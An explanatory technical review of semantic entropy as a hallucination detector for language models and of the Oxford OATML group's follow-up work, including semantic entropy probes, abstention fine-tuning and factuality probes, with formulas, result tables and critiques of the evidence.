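# Semantic entropy probes and OATML's other follow-ups to semantic entropy

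## What semantic entropy measures and what it costs

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. Large differences suggest that the model lacks the answer. Researchers use the measure to detect hallucinations, the plausible-sounding but false statements that language models produce. In one example recounted by Time, a US judge fined two lawyers $5,000 in June 2023 after one of them used ChatGPT to help write a court filing that cited nonexistent cases.

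The method comes from the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML), which Yarin Gal started in 2018. In 2024 the group introduced semantic entropy probes, small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activations, without questioning the model repeatedly. An alternative is to train classifiers directly on examples of right and wrong answers. Researchers still disagree about whether predicting the model's uncertainty or the correctness of its answers makes for a better detector.

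### Confabulations and confident errors

The word "hallucination" covers errors with different causes. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues single out one kind, which they call confabulation. A confabulation is a false answer that is also arbitrary, in that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initializes the model's random choice of words. Their example is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. When asked repeatedly in the same words, a model sometimes names the KRAS mutation G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, which is wrong.

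A confident error is a false answer that the model repeats with the same meaning every time. It may come from a common misconception in the training data, a systematic flaw in the model's reasoning, or training that rewarded a falsehood. A user who asks only once can't tell a confident error from a confabulation. Semantic entropy distinguishes them by measuring how much the answers differ in meaning when the question is asked repeatedly. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times therefore gets the same score as a model that gives the right answer ten times.

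Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop the method, acknowledged in the University of Oxford's press release for the Nature paper, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, that it will not catch consistent mistakes, and said that the most dangerous failures of AI are confident and systematic. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which first proposed the measure, had already warned that the measure offers no protection against models capable of deception.

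### Why word probabilities mislead

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Farquhar and colleagues call the entropy of the answer probabilities naive entropy. It counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two outcomes because they are different strings, even though they mean the same thing.

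Kuhn and colleagues show the effect with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model now answers Paris nine times out of ten. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers first lowers the entropy to 0.33, which reflects the model's uncertainty much better.

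Length causes a further problem, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers have tiny probabilities whatever they mean. To compensate, the 2024 paper averages the log-probabilities over the tokens. According to the paper, this correction has some empirical success but little theory behind it.

### Sampling, grouping and counting

To calculate semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers per question at temperature 1. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. They draw one more answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and mark that answer right or wrong. Ten samples seem to be enough, since Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 and saw no significant gain beyond ten. The choice of temperature matters more. In Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 tests, 0.5 worked best because answers hardly varied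 at lower temperatures and were less accurate at higher ones. At 1.5, many answers were nonsense.

The next step groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true too. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but not the reverse, so they go in separate groups. The algorithm considers each answer together with the question, because a word like "Paris" makes no claim on its own. It takes the answers in turn, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

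Another language model judges the entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model that its developers had tuned for this task. Its judgements matched their hand labels on about 93% of 300 samples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95% of 300 samples from CoQA, where the answers are in a supplied passage. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 for the sentence-length answers in the 2024 paper.

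These judgements can fail in either direction. When the researchers asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The algorithm put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm. The opposite mistake, which hides a real disagreement, appears in OATML's blog post on the Nature paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which of them encephalitis inflames.

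What remains is arithmetic. In the simplest version, which the authors call discrete semantic entropy, only the size of each group counts:

H = −Σ (nₖ/N) ln(nₖ/N)

Here N is the number of sampled answers, nₖ is the number in group k, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose that ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

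| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| All ten different | 2.30 |

The last value is ln 10, the maximum for ten samples. The score applies to the question rather than to any particular answer. A user sees 0.90 whether the answer on the screen comes from the group of six or is the one that matches no other, and even the largest group may be incorrect.

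Still, a model's sampled answers tend to vary more in meaning on questions it gets wrong. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question from OPT-30B, an open model from 2022, and found an average of 3.9 distinct meanings on the questions it got wrong and 1.9 on those it got right.

The fuller version of the measure weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performs about as well, and it also works on models whose providers hide the probabilities. The 2023 formula for the fuller version averaged the groups' log-probabilities equally. They changed it to weight each log-probability by the group's probability, which an OATML post says gives much better results. The post also mentions bugs that made the 2023 results worse than they should have been, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

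Ten samples give only a rough estimate, though. They can miss some of the meanings the model could produce, and the discrete formula ignores any that are missing. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) calculate that, under a simple assumption about how common the different meanings are, ten answers will probably miss at least one whenever more than four are possible. Compared with a reference estimate from 100 answers, the discrete formula's estimates were too low on average. A probe trained on ten-sample entropies is therefore trained on noisy targets that tend to be too low.

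### The price of asking ten times

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that semantic entropy takes five to ten times the computation of an ordinary query, because it needs five to ten extra generations per question. OATML's blog post recommends about five samples but estimates roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer, because it also counts comparing the samples.

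The number of comparisons depends on how much the answers disagree. Ten answers need between nine comparisons, if they all share one meaning, and 45, if they all differ. Each comparison runs in two directions, so the total is between 18 and 90 entailment checks. With a small judge such as DeBERTa, the checks add little time. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the checks are a significant expense.

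Semantic entropy takes more computation on longer texts. To test it on paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. They could not just regenerate each sentence, because a new sample might discuss the person's family where the old one discussed their career. Instead, a model wrote six questions that each claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. That makes 18 extra answers per claim, or an average of nearly 130 per biography, before counting the calls that extract the claims and write the questions. The method beat both baselines they tried, but few services would run it on every paragraph.

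In the Oxford press release, Gal called the extra computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) at Spotify, in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, consider ten generations per prompt prohibitively expensive in many practical cases. Their estimator starts from a prior belief about how many meanings a question allows, updates it with each sample, and can take more samples for harder questions. It matches the original's detection performance with 59% of the samples, which is a useful saving but still means generating about six answers where an ordinary query needs one.

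### Probes and how researchers score them

Another method uses less computation by looking inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, usually by logistic regression. The language model is unchanged, and the probe adds almost no computation beyond generating the single answer.

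A semantic entropy probe learns from labels that mark semantic entropy as high or low, while a correctness probe uses labels that mark the model's past answers as right or wrong.

The usual score for these detectors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUROC measures only ranking, so even a detector with a good AUROC needs a separately chosen threshold before it can flag anything.

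Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three other methods on five question sets and six models, all far weaker than the models of 2026. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Naive entropy, which doesn't group answers by meaning, averaged 0.691, so the grouping added about 0.1. P(True), which prompts the model to judge its own answer, averaged 0.698, and a correctness probe averaged 0.687.

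That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had only 400 training questions per dataset, which is not many for a classifier with thousands of weights, and a correctness probe with more data might have done better. Their test counts every wrong answer, including the confident errors that semantic entropy cannot detect. A correctness probe can in principle learn to detect those too. Because the correctness probe still did worse, the researchers infer that confabulations must be a principal category of error. That inference is weaker if the probe did worse only because it had too little training data.

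GPT-4 graded whether each answer matched the reference. In a comment quoted in Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist at RMIT University in Australia, said that using one language model to evaluate a method built on others seems circular and might be biased. Farquhar and colleagues did, however, compare GPT-4's grades with human ones, and chose it because it did best.

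A probe can be tested in-distribution, on new questions from the dataset used to train it, or in transfer, on a dataset not used in training, such as biomedical questions for a probe trained on trivia. Real users' questions rarely match a training set, so the transfer test is closer to actual use. Farquhar and colleagues found that their correctness probe performed worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Semantic entropy needs no training, so it doesn't depend on new questions resembling a training set. Kossen and colleagues reasoned that a probe might keep some of this robustness if it learned to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness.

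## How semantic entropy probes work and what the 2024 tests found

Kossen and colleagues presented their probes in 2024 as a workshop poster at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They hypothesized that a model's hidden states differ depending on whether its further answers to the same question would agree with each other. If so, a linear probe can detect the difference from a single answer, and only training requires repeated sampling.

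### Training the probe

To build a training set, the researchers give the model a question and let it answer greedily, picking the most likely token at every step. They store the hidden state from one layer and one token position. Then they sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and use them to calculate the question's semantic entropy. Each training example pairs the stored hidden state with that entropy value.

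Training a semantic entropy probe requires only questions, while training a correctness probe also requires a reference answer for each question and a way to grade the model's answers against it.

Logistic regression predicts classes, so the entropies have to become labels, either high or low. Kossen and colleagues choose the threshold that makes each class as uniform as possible. For every candidate threshold they calculate

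E = Σ (H − m_low)² + Σ (H − m_high)²

where H is the entropy of a question, m_low and m_high are the average entropies of the two classes, the first sum runs over the questions below the threshold and the second over the rest. The threshold with the smallest E wins. Regression trees, an older statistical method, split data by the same rule.

Suppose that five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61 and 1.89. If the cut comes after 0.33, the low class averages 0.11 and the high class 1.75. The squared distances from those averages add up to about 0.07 and 0.04, so E is 0.11. The other places to cut do far worse:

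| Low class | High class | E |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.33, 1.61, 1.89 | 1.38 |
| 0, 0, 0.33 | 1.61, 1.89 | 0.11 |
| 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61 | 1.89 | 1.76 |

A question on which nine of ten answers agree (semantic entropy 0.33) therefore gets the same label as one on which all ten agree. The threshold also depends on the training data, so the label "high" is relative to this model and these questions.

The exact threshold seems to matter little. The probes did only slightly worse when the researchers put half of the questions in each class. They also tried soft labels, which turn each entropy into a number between 0 and 1 instead of a class, but saw no improvement in early results.

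The last step is to fit the weights. For a hidden state h, the probe's output is

p(high) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w holds the learned weights and b is a learned constant. The output is the probability that semantic entropy is high, and not an estimate of the entropy itself.

Most of the computation goes into preparing the training data, which happens once per model. With 2,000 training questions, the model has to write 22,000 answers, including the greedy ones, and another model has to compare their meanings. An ordinary processor can then fit the regression. Kossen and colleagues estimate that all their experiments took about 300 GPU-hours.

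### Reading before or after the answer

The researchers tried two token positions. One is the last token of the prompt, which the model processes before writing anything. The other is the last token of the answer, which they call the second-last token because an end-of-text marker follows it.

Probing at the end of the prompt takes less computation than probing at the end of the answer, because the model only has to read the question. A service could use the result to decline a question, or pass it to a person, before the model generates any text. The position also suits the label, since semantic entropy is a property of the question rather than of any one answer. A probe at the end of the answer can also draw on the answer itself, and in the tests it predicted semantic entropy slightly better.

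The choice of layer made more difference. On short answers, predictions of semantic entropy generally improved towards the later layers. On longer answers, the best layer was more often in the middle. The researchers suggest this is because the hidden state near the end of the network mostly serves to predict the next token, which in a full sentence often has more to do with grammar than with the facts. For their main comparisons, they joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, choosing the block that worked best on questions like those in the training dataset. The blocks they chose for longer answers still lay within the last seven of 80 layers, which is odd given that explanation.

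Joining layers gives the probe more weights. For Llama 2 7B, a probe that joins five layers of 4,096 numbers each has 20,480 weights, about ten for every training example. The researchers used a standard penalty on large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in its training set.

### The questions and models

The tests used four question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ Open (questions people typed into Google). The models were Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. All are open models, since only the developer can read a closed model's hidden states.

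In the short-answer tests, the prompt contained five worked examples and asked for an answer "as briefly as possible". Answers averaged about 15 characters, and the probes had 2,000 training examples. The long-answer tests asked for one brief but complete sentence. Those answers were about 100 characters long, and the probes had 1,000 training examples. Even the long answers were much shorter than the multi-paragraph replies that chatbots usually give.

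The researchers scored short answers for correctness by how many words they shared with the reference answer, and had GPT-4 or GPT-4o grade the long ones. Accuracy ranged from 20.7% for Mistral 7B on SQuAD to 88.5% for Llama 3 70B on TriviaQA.

### Predicting semantic entropy itself

A probe can predict semantic entropy well and still be poor at detecting false answers. For semantic entropy, the AUROC measures how well the probe ranks high-entropy questions above low-entropy ones, and it ranged from 0.7 to 0.95 on short answers, depending on the model and dataset. Hidden states clearly carry information about semantic entropy. In *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, Han, Kossen and colleagues later looked for this information in individual neurons.

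Some of the highest scores, those for Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, are less impressive than they look. Even probes on early layers did very well, which made Kossen and colleagues suspicious. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-no questions. If a model answers only yes or no, its semantic entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however uncertain it is. A weak model's semantic entropy on open questions will often be higher. A probe could therefore separate high from low entropy largely by recognising yes-no questions, without detecting anything about the model's knowledge.

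To check that their probes were not relying on such shortcuts, the researchers used TriviaQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer to each question. They normally left the passages out because they make the task too easy. For this test, they took a probe trained without passages and compared its output for Llama 2 7B with and without them. Adding the passages lowered the average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy clustered around 0.9 without passages and also fell when they were added.

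Accuracy in this experiment rose from 26% to 78%. The 26% is puzzling because the paper lists 64.8% elsewhere for the same model giving short answers on the same dataset. The prompt may explain the difference. The paper's usual short-answer prompt includes the five worked examples, but the template shown for this experiment has only the passage and the question. Without examples to copy, a model tends to write longer answers, and grading by shared words would mark many of those wrong. This explanation is a guess, and the starting values of 26% and 1.84 shouldn't be taken as typical of Llama 2 7B on trivia.

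The questions stayed the same, so the experiment rules out a probe that responds only to their topic. But it can't show that the probe tracks uncertainty in particular, because accuracy rose as entropy fell. A probe that tracked correctness would have moved the same way, and one that only detected a long passage might have too.

### Detecting false answers

Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probes catch errors by comparing them with correctness probes, which they call accuracy probes. They trained both kinds on the same number of examples and used the best block of layers for each. Here, AUROC measures how well a probe ranks false answers above true ones. The table shows the semantic entropy probe's average lead across the datasets, with its standard error, in AUROC points of 0.01. A minus sign means that the correctness probe did better.

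| Model and answer length | In-distribution | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, short | +2.8 ± 1.4 | +10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | +2.1 ± 0.8 | +9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, short | −0.5 ± 2.6 | +7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, short | +1.3 ± 0.7 | +7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, long | −1.9 ± 7.5 | +2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, long | −2.0 ± 2.1 | +6.2 ± 1.9 |

Semantic entropy probes and correctness probes roughly tie in-distribution. That is a good result for semantic entropy probes, which are trained without access to the correct answers, although *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports a correctness probe nine points ahead on TriviaQA with the newer Llama 3.2 3B. For Llama 2 70B's long answers, the gap between the probes varied widely across datasets (standard error 7.5), so the average of −1.9 is not very informative.

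In transfer, the semantic entropy probe led in every row. A lead of ten points means that it would correctly order about ten more out of every 100 pairs of one false and one true answer. All six leads are at least two and a half times their standard errors, though a standard error estimated from four datasets is rough. The table gives only differences, so a probe can lead by ten points in transfer and still do much worse there than on familiar questions.

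The paper describes the transfer test in two ways. In a caption to the layer-by-layer plots, each probe is trained on every dataset except the one used for testing. But for the tables and bar charts, according to the appendix, each probe was trained on a single dataset. The BioASQ score, for example, is the average for three probes, one trained on TriviaQA, one on SQuAD and one on NQ Open. Training on a single dataset makes the transfer column a demanding test, since a probe that has seen only one kind of question has little chance to learn what different kinds have in common. It may also be harsher than real use, where a developer would probably train on everything available.

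The choice of layers could have biased the comparison. The researchers chose each probe's block of layers by its in-distribution score, and the layers that are best for recognising correct answers on familiar questions may not be the best in transfer. For Mistral 7B, the correctness probe used layers 12 to 16 of 32, while the semantic entropy probe used the last five. But the semantic entropy probes also generally did better when the researchers plotted transfer results layer by layer for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, so the choice of layers doesn't explain their lead, at least for those two models.

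The lead was particularly large on BioASQ, at least for Llama 2 7B, and yes-no questions might again be part of the reason. Random guesses on yes-no questions with balanced answers are right half the time, whereas the model got only 43.3% of BioASQ right overall. A probe that gives yes-no questions low scores because few answers are possible would therefore rank some of the easier questions as safe. The paper did not report results with the yes-no questions removed, which would have settled whether they contributed to the lead.

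Semantic entropy, naive entropy and P(True), which all sample ten answers, did better than both kinds of probe in the transfer tests. These methods have an advantage there because the two entropies need no training data and P(True) uses only a few examples in its prompt. The probe achieves most of their performance with almost no extra computation per question.

Predicting semantic entropy more accurately would close some of that gap, but it would not help with confident errors. These have low semantic entropy, so the probe is trained to rate them as safe. A correctness probe is trained on labels that mark them as wrong, but that helps only if the model's hidden states differ between confident errors and correct answers.

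### The argument for uncertainty as the target

Kossen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the transfer results. They suggest that hidden states should encode semantic entropy more readily than correctness, because semantic entropy is a property of the model and correctness depends on the outside world. Correctness probes may also learn cues that work only on the dataset that supplied their labels. Both explanations support training detectors on uncertainty, but some steps in the argument have stronger evidence than others.

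Semantic entropy is almost by definition a property of the model, because it depends on what the model would answer and is calculated without a reference answer. It also depends on the sampling temperature and the judge of entailment, so it isn't purely internal. "Semantic Entropy Probes" adds that correctness labels can be noisy, which is fair, since counting shared words will sometimes mark a good answer wrong. But entropies estimated from ten samples are noisy too, so noise alone isn't a reason to train probes on entropy rather than correctness, or the reverse.

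There is direct evidence that hidden states encode semantic entropy more readily than correctness. On in-distribution short answers from four models, probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with a clearly higher AUROC than correctness probes had for correctness. The researchers treat AUROC as a fair measure of difficulty because it doesn't depend on how common each class is. They chose the entropy threshold to make the classes distinct, but a simple half-and-half split gave similar results. A more serious problem is that semantic entropy can be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge, as the yes-no questions show. The researchers did not measure how much such cues contribute on the other datasets.

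The argument then also assumes that a property which is easier to read on familiar questions will transfer better to unfamiliar ones, which doesn't follow. A probe that had learned to spot yes-no questions would score well on BioASQ, but that skill wouldn't help it on trivia. The transfer results fit the paper's explanation, but they are also what it is meant to explain, so they can't count as independent evidence for it.

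Correctness probes may transfer poorly because they pick up dataset-specific cues, but this remains a conjecture. The researchers give the example of a probe that learns to recognise a subject on which the model happens to do well or badly. Such a probe would perform well in-distribution and fail wherever that subject rarely comes up. This explanation is plausible and would produce the pattern in the table, but the researchers did not examine what their correctness probes had learned. Probes trained on truth labels don't always transfer poorly, either. A 2024 forum report, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, found that they carry over to other datasets surprisingly well. However, those probes mostly judged statements supplied to the model, and detecting a false statement may be a different task from detecting an error in the model's own answer.

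One could test the conjecture by training correctness probes on many varied datasets. Cues that work on only one dataset would then help little, so the gap in transfer should shrink if the conjecture is right. If the caption to the layer-by-layer plots is accurate, training on three datasets was not enough to close the gap.

Semantic entropy probes also have a practical advantage over correctness probes. Training them requires no reference answers, so Kossen and colleagues propose using questions written by another language model or ordinary text from the web. They expect that much larger training sets would bring the probes closer to ten-sample semantic entropy and might allow probes more complex than linear ones. A correctness probe would presumably benefit from more data too, but someone would have to supply the answers.

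## What OATML did next

For about a year after the probes, researchers at OATML kept using semantic entropy, including to teach a model when to decline a question. In 2025 they built a new probe for long texts and trained it on correctness instead of semantic entropy.

### Refining the measure and testing it in medicine

Semantic entropy treats any two answers as either the same or different. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses degrees of similarity instead. If one answer entails the other but not vice versa, as with "1 October 1998" and "1998", the pair gets three-quarters of the weight of a full match, which should reduce false alarms like the one about BSkyB. The method turns these weights into a matrix and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues, which is low when the answers are close in meaning. The paper proves that semantic entropy is a special case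 of this measure. On TriviaQA, the new measure raised the AUROC for Llama 2 70B from 0.77 to 0.84, but it still needs ten answers per question.

Doctors at Oxford worked with OATML to test the original measure. In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have trained on them. The researchers rewrote the multiple-choice items as short-answer questions and sampled ten answers to each. They compared semantic entropy with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the words of its own answer.

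The journal version, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, covers 1,670 questions. GPT-4o got about half of them right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, and perplexity had 0.62. Three specialists also graded the answers to 105 questions. Measured against their grades, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 and perplexity 0.57. The specialists accepted 90% of the answers when all ten samples fell into one group, 11% when there were two groups, and hardly any when there were more.

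The 0.97 is probably too high, because the researchers graded a different answer for each measure. For perplexity they graded the sample with the lowest perplexity, and for semantic entropy the largest group. When two groups tied for largest, they counted the question as wrong. A question whose ten samples all had different meanings was therefore always counted as wrong, which favours semantic entropy because it gives such questions its highest score. When the samples formed six to eight groups, the specialists accepted between a third and a half of the lowest-perplexity answers but none of the largest groups. In the main test the two ways of grading gave almost the same accuracy (50% and 51%), so the rule probably mattered less there.

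The specialists also found that the grouping was fully correct for only 30% of the questions, so semantic entropy evidently tolerates many grouping errors. One in ten unanimous answers was wrong, and semantic entropy could not help with these confident errors. The study compared it only with perplexity, so the results don't show how a detector trained on correctness would have done.

### Teaching a model to decline questions

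Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of label in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, though they trained the language model itself rather than a probe. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (trained it further on new examples) to decline questions it was unsure about.

For each of 2,000 training questions, the model wrote one answer at temperature 0.1 and ten at temperature 1. If the semantic entropy of the ten answers was above a threshold, the researchers trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer." Otherwise they trained it to give its own low-temperature answer, right or wrong, which meant training it to repeat its confident errors.

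The main competing method was the earlier R-Tuning, which teaches a model to decline the questions it got wrong. A variant, R-Tuning-U, measures the entropy of the answer strings without grouping them by meaning.

Accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer would be a poor score, because a model could do well by declining nearly everything. Tjandra and colleagues instead propose the Accuracy-Engagement Distance (AED):

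AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)]

Here D is the number of questions, C the number answered correctly and I the number answered incorrectly. Scores range from 0 for a model that answers everything correctly to 1 for one that answers everything incorrectly. With 2,500 questions, a model that answers them all and gets 70% right scores 0.30. If it answers only ten and gets seven right, it scores 0.71, about the same as if it had declined them all.

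The table shows average AEDs, with Llama 3 70B as the judge of entailment.

| Answers and test | Semantic entropy labels | Correctness labels (R-Tuning) | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, in-distribution | 0.364 | 0.399 | 0.380 |
| Sentences, transfer | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, in-distribution | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.467 |
| Short answers, transfer | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.525 |

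Semantic entropy labels did best in every row. They reduced AED by 7% to 9% relative to correctness labels and by up to 30.1% relative to R-Tuning-U. In the paper's introduction, the 30.1% figure is described as a reduction in hallucination rates, although it is a reduction in AED. The results also depended on the judge. With the much smaller DeBERTa as judge, semantic entropy labels scored 0.411 on in-distribution sentences, worse than both correctness labels and no fine-tuning.

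The comparison wasn't quite even, either. The researchers tried nine thresholds for semantic entropy, which control how often the model learns to decline, and kept the one with the lowest AED on 500 held-back questions. R-Tuning has no such setting, so a model that gets most of its training questions wrong learns to decline most questions. That may be what happened with SQuAD, where Llama 3 8B got well under half of the questions right. After training on SQuAD with correctness labels, its sentence answers on BioASQ scored 0.451, compared with 0.327 for semantic entropy labels and 0.318 without any fine-tuning. Some earlier methods have an adjustable threshold on the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct, and including one of them would have made the comparison fairer.

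Choosing the threshold by AED also requires graded answers, so the method as tested still used correctness labels, though only for 500 questions. The in-distribution scores come from those same 500 questions, so the transfer rows are better evidence.

Kossen and colleagues conjectured that models trained on correctness labels learn dataset-specific cues. If so, more varied training data should narrow the gap between correctness labels and semantic entropy labels. Tjandra and colleagues trained some models on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ together and tested them on SQuAD. For sentence answers, semantic entropy labels did better by 0.024, compared with an average of 0.006 after training on one of the three datasets at a time. The gap was wider with varied data, contrary to the conjecture's prediction, but both gaps are small and three datasets are not many.

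### How factuality probes work

For long texts, semantic entropy needs many extra samples per claim. Han, Band and colleagues (2025) avoid this sampling in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*.

Their method uses a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to split a single long answer into separate claims and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. The researchers then feed each claim to a language model, take the hidden state at the claim's last token, and pass it to a classifier that estimates the probability that the claim is true. They colour the matching words in the original text on a scale from red to green. In one example, a model's biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin falsely claimed that he was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and the probe gave this claim a 0.48 probability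 of being true.

The classifier is either logistic regression or a set of decision trees, and the trees did only slightly better. The choice of token mattered far more. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the last token had an AUROC of about 0.80, while probes on the first token had 0.55, little better than guessing. This makes sense because a hidden state in these models depends only on the text up to its token, and the first token of a claim contains almost no information about the rest of it.

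Like semantic entropy probes, factuality probes apply a simple classifier to a hidden state, but their labels come from automated fact-checkers that look for evidence on the web or in Wikipedia. A semantic entropy probe uses a hidden state from when the model processes a question or writes its answer, while a factuality probe uses one from when a model reads a finished claim, with the rest of the text removed.

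Han and colleagues measured a labelling cost of about $6.60 per 1,000 claims for the web-based checker, two-thirds of it for searches, so labelling their largest training set of 4,469 claims would cost about $30. This low cost weakens one of the practical arguments for semantic entropy probes, that they need no reference answers. But the fact-checkers can make mistakes, and the researchers treat their verdicts as the truth in both training and testing. The fact-checkers also work only where there is something to look up, so claims about a company's internal documents or a new research question would still be hard to label.

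### What the factuality probes found

Han and colleagues trained their probes on claims from LongFact, a set of prompts on many topics, and tested them on biographies of 30 people from the FActScore benchmark. All the results in this table therefore come from transfer tests. The first column of scores is for text written by the model that the probe reads, and the second is for text written by GPT-4o-mini.

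| Model that reads the claims | AUROC on its own text | AUROC on GPT-4o-mini's text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.708 |

Probes do slightly better on bigger models. Going from 3 billion to 405 billion parameters adds 0.03 to the score on the model's own text and 0.08 on GPT-4o-mini's. The trend doesn't hold on text from other closed systems. A probe on the 8B model scored 0.732 on text by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, while one on the 70B model scored 0.701. Both did worse on text by Perplexity, at 0.628 and 0.605.

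It is less clear what the probes detect. When the 8B model was given claims generated by the 405B model, its probe scored 0.767, at least as good as the 405B model's probe, which scored 0.758 on text from the same model. The 8B model has no access to any uncertainty in the 405B model during generation, so its probe must be using something else, perhaps information about the subject stored in the 8B model. Han and colleagues suggest that different models represent factuality in similar ways. Another possibility is that some kinds of claim, such as those about awards or exact dates, are more often false whichever model generates them, and that the probe learns to recognise them. A baseline classifier given only the words of each claim would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not include one.

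They did swap the training and test sets, using Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on LongFact scored 0.80 on other LongFact claims and 0.75 on biographies. A probe trained on biographies, the narrower set, scored 0.86 on other biographical claims but only 0.71 on LongFact, a drop of 0.15 instead of 0.05. This fits the conjecture that correctness probes pick up dataset-specific cues, and it suggests that varied training data help, contrary to the small abstention test on SQuAD. Part of the larger drop may come from an inflated 0.86, because the researchers pooled the claims from all topics before splitting them for validation, so claims about the same person could appear on both sides of the split.

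Han and colleagues also call the probes well calibrated, which normally means that about 70% of the claims with a score of 0.7 are true. Their evidence is that accuracy rises as they discard the claims with the lowest scores. This shows that the probes rank claims sensibly, but not that the probabilities are right. For the 3B model, discarding claims by score worked better than discarding them at random only after more than 70% were gone.

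### Against semantic entropy on long texts

In the same tests, the factuality probes did better than semantic entropy and P(True). They roughly matched the best of the sampling methods, which generate several versions of a text and score each claim by how it connects to them. With ten samples from the 405B model, one of these methods needs about 100 times as much computation as the probe. Semantic entropy needed so much computation that the researchers tested it on only a random fifth of the claims.

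The probes still depend on GPT-4o-mini to split the text into claims. If it splits a sentence badly, the probe scores a claim that isn't in the original text. Han and colleagues describe this step as a bottleneck, and Obeso and colleagues' probes avoid it by scoring named entities as they appear in the text. The factuality probe also can't detect contradictions between claims, because it reads each one alone. The paper opens with models that write tens of thousands of tokens, but the researchers capped their test texts at 512 tokens, or roughly a page. OATML has continued to work on long texts, and lists a June 2026 paper titled *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*.

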